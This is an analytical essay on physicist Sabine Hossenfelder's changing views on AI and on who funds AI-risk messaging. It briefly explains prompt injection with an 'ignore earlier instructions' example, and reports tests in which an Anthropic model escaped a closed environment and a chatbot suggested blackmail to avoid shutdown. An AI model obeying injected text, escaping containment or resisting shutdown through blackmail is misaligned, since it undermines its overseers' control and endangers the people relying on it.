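In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude can also reason without writing anything down. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) describes a separate area inside the model, which the company calls J-space, where Claude notices bugs in code or works on things unrelated to the text it is producing. Anthropic's paper uses the word "conscious" more than 200 times, but the company doesn't call Claude conscious. The finding makes it harder to deny that AI thinks, but does little to settle whether it is conscious.

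Hossenfelder's position on consciousness had shifted a little by April 2025. In 2023 she held that nobody knew what to look for inside a computer, but now she treated self-awareness as something to look for and was confident that Claude didn't have it. Some users had reached the opposite conclusion, and she discussed them on 9 July in *These People Believe They Made AI Sentient* (2025). A few believed that chatbots were lost souls trapped inside computers. She asked whether these people were just trolling and answered "I think not". Such users rely mostly on what a chatbot tells them, which on her 2023 view is not evidence of consciousness.

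### A good reader of old papers

Later that spring, Hossenfelder questioned AI's progress as well as its consciousness. In *The AI Revolution Hiding in Obscure Research*, as TwinMind summarises it, she called the latest models incremental. She said that users had found OpenAI's GPT-4.5 underwhelming, and that the company's o3 hallucinated (gave confident false answers) more often and still couldn't count the letters in "strawberry". She also cited an essay by Dean Valentine about AI start-up founders, who repeatedly saw newly announced models get good benchmark scores but then do mediocre work. She concluded that LLMs had reached diminishing returns and that significant progress would take "something really new".

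Her candidate was world models, systems that learn how the physical world behaves by interacting with it and continue to learn after training. Google DeepMind's Genie 2, for example, generates three-dimensional environments in which AI agents can practise. World models would fill the gap she noticed in 2023, when she blamed ChatGPT's mistake about Toronto on its lack of a three-dimensional model of the Earth. Her diagnosis of diminishing returns has not held up well. The model o3 could recognise a Californian beach from a photograph, and the systems that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 were successors of the LLMs that had disappointed her.

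She was warmer about AI in an interview with the physics organisation FirstPrinciples, published on 22 July. She told Colin Hunter (2025), in *Sabine Hossenfelder on AI, bad physics, and why science needs reform*, that she had given an LLM a confusing claim from a decades-old paper. It answered that the claim was broken and suggested why. She checked, and it was right. Physicists can't keep up with everything their colleagues publish, and she thought LLMs were good at reading a lot quickly and working out how it fits together. In 2024 she had expected AGI to do this, but an ordinary chatbot was now doing some of it for her.

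In a similar case in 2026, Claude found a computational error in an appendix to a well-known physics paper from the 1980s. The mathematician Peter Woit mentions it in his blog post *AI and Chiral Fermions* (2026).

Hunter writes that Hossenfelder "isn't an AI doomer", but the phrase is his. Their interview was about AI in science, not extinction, so it doesn't show that she had given up the worries she expressed in 2023 and 2024.

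Hossenfelder praised AI tools but said, "They're not truly creative." As an example, she described her own work on the idea that dark matter is a type of superfluid, which needs knowledge from two areas of physics. So few people work on both that many of the connections between them go unmade. She thought AI might help make these connections, but only after physics had come through a "valley of despair".

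By 11 August people were sharing her video "We Are Underestimating AI". A week later her podcast, *Science with Sabine*, led its digest with "Stunning! AI 'Creativity' Is Highly Predictable, Researchers Find". The two titles are compatible, because a system can be predictable and still do more than people expect. Titles also have to attract viewers, so they are a poor guide to how confident she was.

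### Three unfixable problems

Her most pessimistic statement of the year came in a video dated 20 October. In the description, reproduced in Video Highlight's *Current AI Models have 3 Unfixable Problems*, she addressed the common assumption that current models can't yet reason like a human but eventually will. "I don't think so," she wrote, and said she would discuss three problems that were "fundamentally unsolvable".

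One problem was hallucination. Hossenfelder discussed an OpenAI paper that proposed rewarding models for admitting uncertainty. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess can only help. If a wrong answer instead loses *c* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent sure. Critics objected that users want answers. Hossenfelder saw merit on both sides. She thought hallucinations would become rarer without disappearing and found that acceptable, so even by her own account they were not much of an obstacle.

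She was firmer about prompt injection, where someone slips new instructions into the text a model is reading, such as an order to ignore its earlier instructions and write a poem. An LLM receives its instructions and the text it reads as one stream and can't reliably tell them apart. According to BriefRead's *Current AI Models have 3 Unfixable Problems*, another machine-made summary, she expected this to keep LLMs untrustworthy for many tasks. She may well be right, but that wouldn't mean LLMs can't reach human-level intelligence. People also fall for forged instructions, and companies deal with this by limiting what any one employee can do alone.

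The remaining problem, generalisation, matters most for science. Hossenfelder said that current models interpolate between their training examples but can't extrapolate beyond them. When she asked for a video of the planet Jupiter using a vacuum cleaner, she got garbage. She thought this was a serious obstacle to using AI in research, and that the current generation of generative AI would not go far. In her view, AGI needed networks for abstract reasoning, which would take any kind of input and work in a logical language without words. She saw neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, as a first step.

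Most of what she said in 2025 is consistent, since people can underrate LLMs as tools even if LLMs are unoriginal and feel nothing. But her view in October 2025 is in tension with her forecast of June 2024. She had already said in the forecast that AI would need symbolic reasoning, and she still had roughly the same goal in mind in October 2025, but she no longer seemed to think that the industry was moving toward it.

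### Creativity after the proofs of 2026

Hossenfelder did not tell Hunter what would count as true creativity, so that verdict is hard to test. Her October claim that LLMs can't get beyond their training data is easier to test. If it is right, LLMs shouldn't be able to solve problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computer science. Scott Aaronson reports in "The Mathocalypse" that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann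 hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

The first of these is better evidence of creativity, because an expert commented on how new the idea was. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so it is harder to tell whose ideas are in the proof. One could still describe Moshkovitz's new construction, like most human mathematics, as a recombination of known mathematics.

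One defence of Hossenfelder's October argument is that a neural network working with a logical checker resembles the neurosymbolic systems she recommended. Both proofs exist in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. But the ideas still have to come from the network or the people guiding it, not from the checker.

Her verdict fits physics, her own field, better. In 2026 the physicist Matt von Hippel challenged AI companies to solve one of the big problems in scattering amplitudes, the quantities physicists use to calculate how particles collide. Anthropic's staff gave Claude a one-sentence task in a simplified theory, with nine levels of quantum corrections, and told it to keep going while they slept. Claude finished at a cost of one to two thousand dollars, and the physicist Lance Dixon validated the result. Woit points out that Claude seems to have used known methods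 throughout.

A second result came from Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist spending a year at OpenAI. Physicists can calculate the effects of the strong force by replacing continuous space and time with a grid of points. The grid causes problems for the weak force, which treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. In 1998 Martin Lüscher found a way around this for the simplest class of theories. Craig proposed a strategy for extending Lüscher's method, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the work on a proof that covers further cases, including the one that occurs in nature. The paper is 123 pages long.

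Woit calls it a modest advance. He thinks Craig and Astra pushed forward a programme that researchers had largely abandoned for good reason, and that real progress would need a deeper idea than current AI can offer. But as far as Woit knows, Craig had never published on this kind of theory. Astra supplied expertise he lacked, which is close to the help across specialities that Hossenfelder had hoped for with dark matter.

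The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work and published the results in November 2026 as "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" None of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by humans.

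These findings are compatible with the proofs. A famous conjecture comes with the question already chosen and a clear standard for success, so a company can try many problems and publish what works. OpenAI ran a model on about 4,000 open problems with simple prompts and released 722 papers. The models at Epoch had to judge for themselves which ideas were worth pursuing, and they did it badly. "Not truly creative" was a fair description of the chatbots of July 2025. It no longer applies to finding proofs, though it still largely applies to deciding what to work on.

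Hossenfelder has tested AI in this way herself. Woit links to her account of using AI agents on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI announced a solution to the problem in September 2026, after an effort that by one estimate cost more than $10 million.

### The flood of papers

In the Hunter interview, she also predicted that AI would bury theoretical physics in worthless papers. She said the routine for producing them was already nearly automatic. A physicist invents a particle that nobody has a reason to expect, adjusts the parameters until the model more or less works, and submits a paper that a journal will almost certainly accept. The main limit on the number of such papers is the time they take to write, and LLMs remove most of that time.

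The number of papers does seem to have gone up. Woit reported in autumn 2026 that physicists were posting significantly more preprints each month in high-energy theory, the field Hossenfelder criticises most, and he called the increase "clearly due to LLM use". He hadn't heard of many significant new results among them. But he gave no figures in that post, and a higher count doesn't prove that the extra papers are worthless. Some may contain good results that physicists now write up faster.

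Hossenfelder had worried about recycled ideas drowning out original ones. With OpenAI's 722 papers, mathematicians instead faced new results arriving much faster than anyone could read them. Woit called the papers a "slopocalypse" and complained that they were in no useful order and that some of the proofs were wrong, but many of the papers answered questions that mathematicians had asked and failed to answer.

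She also hoped that the flood would make pointless research so conspicuous that physicists would have to change their standards. There is little sign of this yet. Woit has proposed that anyone who proves a theorem with AI should publish exactly how they did it, as experimenters describe their equipment, and a group of mathematicians advising OpenAI has called for much the same. Such a rule would help people judge AI proofs, but it would not stop physicists from publishing papers about particles that nobody needs.

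## September 2026: the video on money offered for AI-risk messages

On 5 September 2026 Hossenfelder published the video "I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us". According to a machine-generated summary, she named the Center for AI Safety and ControlAI as organisations that fund creators who warn of extinction, and OpenAI, Google and a group called Build American AI as funders on the other side. Such a summary is too unreliable to establish who made her the offer, how much it was for, what conditions it carried or how she answered. Her claim that both sides pay for messages is easier to check, because reporters had already covered some of the payments.

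### Who pays creators

ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns for a global ban on superintelligence, is open about paying YouTubers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, from April 2026, it sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science show SciShow that got 1.8 million views. Another paid collaboration got 1.6 million. All the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had a combined total of just over 8,000 views.

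Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, explained the strategy by citing a "massive awareness gap" and said that people now get much of their information from creators. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the group's plan for approaching governments, made a similar case in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026). He argued that other organisations worry too much about persuading people, when most voters and policymakers have never heard of the risk. If he is right, buying reach is ordinary publicity, like a charity's advertisement. But one of the videos ControlAI made with creators was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", which does more than tell people that a debate exists.

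Other groups also fund creators. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, has funded 30 projects since 2025 and plans to spend $100,000 a month. That would be $1.2 million a year, far less than the hundreds of millions that wealthy donors spent over the past decade on getting elite institutions to take the risk seriously. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supports experienced creators for eight weeks and requires 60 per cent of what they make in that time to be about AI's effects on society.

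So Hossenfelder was right about ControlAI. The Inquirer's report does not mention the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind a 2023 statement on extinction risk, so it neither confirms nor contradicts what she reportedly said about that group.

The evidence about the other side is similarly uneven. Build American AI has funded a campaign to spread pro-AI messages and stoke fears about China. It is linked to a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on US elections) bankrolled by executives at OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Executives' money isn't quite company money, but the Philadelphia Inquirer lists OpenAI itself, along with Meta, among the backers of super PACs that attack "doomers". It does not list Google. The article also discloses that the Washington Post has a content partnership with OpenAI.

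How much a funder controls varies a lot. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) ran in the newsletter Understanding AI in November 2026. The article is about physicists, and a line at the top names its sponsor, a podcast about AI from the non-profit 80,000 Hours. The Frame Fellowship influences the choice of subject, but a fellow can meet its quota with videos about automation at work. ControlAI has gone further with at least one animated video. Miotti helped write the script, and his organisation gave extensive feedback through rounds of revision.

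Hossenfelder's title describes an offer to pay for a conclusion. The title is unfair if the sponsor only wanted a labelled advertisement in a video whose content she controlled. Green's case shows that a creator can take the money without adopting the opinion. After making the paid episode, he told the Inquirer that he leaned towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he took the other views seriously and had interviewed people who held them.

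### What a payment does to the evidence

Whether somebody paid for a warning and whether the danger is real are separate questions. A paid warning can be true, but it should usually persuade people less than one a creator volunteers, and simple probability shows by how much. Bayes' rule can be written as

new odds = old odds × *P*(warnings | danger) / *P*(warnings | no danger)

where the fraction compares how likely the warnings would be if the danger were real with how likely they would be if it weren't.

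Suppose a viewer starts with odds of 1 to 100 that the danger is real and then sees ten videos that warn of it. If the creators reached their views independently, and each was twice as likely to give the warning if the danger was real, the fraction is 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 and the viewer's odds rise to about 10 to 1. If one funder wrote the script for all ten, the videos reflect only the funder's judgement, so the fraction is 2 and the odds rise only to 1 to 50. If the funder would have paid for the videos whether or not the danger was real, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change.

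Real cases lie between these extremes, because some creators accept an offer only if they find the message plausible, so their acceptance is some evidence for it. But a funder can keep asking until ten people agree. Viewers will see ten videos whether it asked 12 creators or 200, and they rarely hear about the refusals. A creator who makes an offer public shows them a little of this process, which may be the most useful thing about Hossenfelder's video.

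Nothing in this calculation lowers the odds below 1 to 100. If a funder paid for a warning, that is a reason to disregard its repetition and look at the argument itself. Miotti gave his argument in *Superintelligent AI*, an interview with the YouTuber Dave Farina. He said companies are training AI systems to pursue long-term goals without supervision, and that even the developers don't know exactly why the systems do what they do. He described a test in which an Anthropic model, Mythos, escaped from a closed computing environment and emailed an engineer to say so. He thought the danger comes from what a system can do, whether or not it is conscious.

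Viewers can check such claims against the companies' own publications, no matter who paid for the video. It is much less certain what the tests imply about extinction. The Inquirer reports that most experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. They think the forecasts overestimate existing technology and underestimate how complicated the real world is. This is a strong objection to the claim that current systems are about to kill everybody, but a weaker one to Miotti's position, since he worries mainly about systems that companies have not yet built.

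David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the bolder claim in November 2025 that "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, had reshaped the American debate (Fortune, 2025). As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent in the United States. The foundation replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing the risks and realising the benefits.

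The poll can't support Sacks's conclusion, because China and the United States differ in many other ways that could affect opinions of AI. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, is also evidence against it. The research found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and harm to relationships. If donors had bought the American public's distrust of AI, the danger they paid to publicise would probably rank higher.

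Creators also have a reason to exaggerate when nobody sponsors them. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail he had found deep in the company's paper. It then reached 10 million views. Creators have the same incentive to put "AI Will Kill Us" in a title, even if the rest of the title distances them from the claim.

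### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Hossenfelder's video came just before the largest public argument about AI and extinction so far. In a thread on X, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) dates the thread to Tuesday, which was 8 September. Hossenfelder had published three days earlier, so she wasn't responding to him, though viewers who found her video later that week could easily have thought she was.

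The same Tuesday, OpenAI announced its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, so that week's news included both a warning about where AI might lead and a demonstration of what it could do. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* attributes the result to 10,000 AI agents working under the direction of mathematicians. Hossenfelder made a video about the result the next day.

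Coxon's post had more than 110 million views by the time Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. It attracted more attention after Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

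Critics quickly pointed out how little Coxon had disclosed. According to Fortune (2026), the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and said he gave no specific instances of negligence that anyone could correct. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was offering broad ideas rather than exposing wrongdoing at a particular company. The criticism is fair if the post is judged as whistleblowing, but it matters less if Coxon's point was that the whole industry's aim is dangerous, since the companies announce that aim themselves.

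Coxon gave up his job, which is some evidence that he meant what he said and wasn't selling something, although Tenbarge notes that he had reportedly held it for only about six weeks, or a few months at most. His resignation also doesn't show that he is right about the danger.

Several commentators thought the warnings served the AI companies' commercial interests. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argued that predictions of disaster generate press and impress investors. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed, and Tenbarge blamed a billionaire campaign to profit from people's panic. Anthropic did have a lot at stake that week, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public at a price that could value the company at $2 trillion.

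Miotti's answer is that investors who took the risk of extinction seriously would expect governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, which would cut the companies' value. He compared it to news that Apple had started a nuclear weapons programme, which nobody would dismiss as a way to sell the next iPhone. The comparison is a little weak, because an investor may believe that AI is extremely powerful and ignore the risk of extinction. But Hubinger also said his employer lacked a plan for controlling its future product, and it's hard to see why a marketing department would want that in the news weeks before a share sale. OpenAI's support for super PACs that attack "doomers" also counts against the theory that the whole industry promotes the fear.

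Hubinger's estimate was not unusual. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. Even if nobody paid for these estimates, they are not fully independent evidence, because people in a small field read the same arguments and talk to each other. Four similar estimates therefore count for less than four independent ones, just as several videos written from one script count for less than several made independently.

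### What Hossenfelder thinks of the danger

In June 2024, Hossenfelder considered alignment a serious problem but worried more about people misusing a superintelligence. The title of her 2026 video doesn't contradict either view, since a person can object to paid warnings and still think the danger is real.

Her closest earlier statement comes from late November 2025. According to Skeptophilia's *The downward spiral* (2025), she said that asking whether AI is conscious is pointless because consciousness is a matter of degree. She thought AI was approaching it and that people were entirely unprepared. She said computers were already intelligent by the standard of the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether it can pass for a person in conversation, and that people had begun to mistake human work for AI's. The blogger had the impression that she thought nothing could be done about any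 of this.

That is a considerable change from April 2025, when she said Claude was "nowhere near conscious". It is also gloomier than one would expect, given that she had said a month earlier that current models had unfixable problems. According to Skeptophilia, she also expected the AI bubble to burst. But her worry in November was about how people would cope with machines that seem like minds, which could become a serious problem without an AI takeover or further improvement in AI.

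### Her own reliability

The day after Hossenfelder's video came out, the climate-sceptic site Watts Up With That posted about it. Worrall (2026), in *I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us*, introduced the video as a story of "murky motives, politics, underhand tactics and unexpected twists". The site lists climate risks in a menu headed "Claimed Dangers", so its regular readers probably needed little persuading that money lies behind a scientific warning. Hossenfelder can't choose who shares her work, and one post doesn't show what most viewers thought.

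But some of her critics think she encourages this sort of distrust. Jonathan Jarry makes the most detailed case in *Sabine Hossenfelder Asks If Science Is Dying. It’s Not*, a 2025 article for the McGill Office for Science and Society. He praises her skill at explaining difficult science but objects to her alarmist language. She had said that particle physics was dying, then physics, then science as a whole, and the thumbnail of one video read "Academia is Communism". Jarry, who has chaired a committee that reviews grant applications, calls it ludicrous to describe the whole system as a scam.

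Hossenfelder's case is much stronger when she keeps to particle physics. In a 2017 letter to *Nature Physics*, she discussed a faint signal that two CERN experiments had reported in December 2015. Physicists wrote more than 600 papers to explain it before new data showed, by August 2016, that it was a statistical fluke. She asked what such explanations were worth if hundreds could appear within months for something that didn't exist. Discussing the subject with FirstPrinciples in 2025, she said that GPT would help anyone who wanted "more nonsense", but that making progress was harder. This is a good answer to people who deny that her old field has a problem, but it doesn't justify telling the public that science is failing. Jarry's list of recent successes, which includes mRNA vaccines and the detection of gravitational waves, is a good reason to doubt that claim.

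Jarry suspects "audience capture", in which creators drift towards whatever their viewers reward. Hossenfelder's complaints about academia tend to get more views than her science videos, and more views bring advertising revenue, better sponsorship deals and donations. When Jarry wrote, supporters were paying Hossenfelder 14,750 Canadian dollars a month through the membership site Patreon. Jarry had no direct evidence that this influenced her and said only that it couldn't be ruled out.

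Hossenfelder's own videos carry sponsors, so she can consistently object to sponsors who want to choose her conclusions, but not to sponsorship itself. Income from thousands of supporters makes it easier for her to turn down any one sponsor. It also gives her a reason to keep those supporters happy, and a video about hidden money suits an audience that already distrusts institutions.

People who work on AI risk had also criticised Hossenfelder. In May 2024, *Throwing the institutional baby out with the bathwater* (Foulkes, 2024) called her video on the closure of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risks, superficial and sensationalist. Hossenfelder had also criticised longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority, and had drawn attention to its ties to Silicon Valley billionaires. She was therefore interested in who pays for warnings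 of extinction before 2026.

Jarry cites criticism of Hossenfelder by Farina, who has approached AI very differently. Farina ended an earlier video by directing viewers to ControlAI, and he later invited Miotti on to answer objections. This isn't evidence that ControlAI paid him, since people also promote causes they find convincing. Farina admits that he knows little about technology and isn't sure of his own position.

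Hossenfelder has asked viewers to rely on private correspondence before. In February 2025 she read out an email that she said a physicist had sent her in confidence, about how her criticism could harm people's jobs. Viewers could not check whether it was genuine. An offer of money is easier to verify if she shows who sent it and on what terms, because the organisation can then confirm or deny it.
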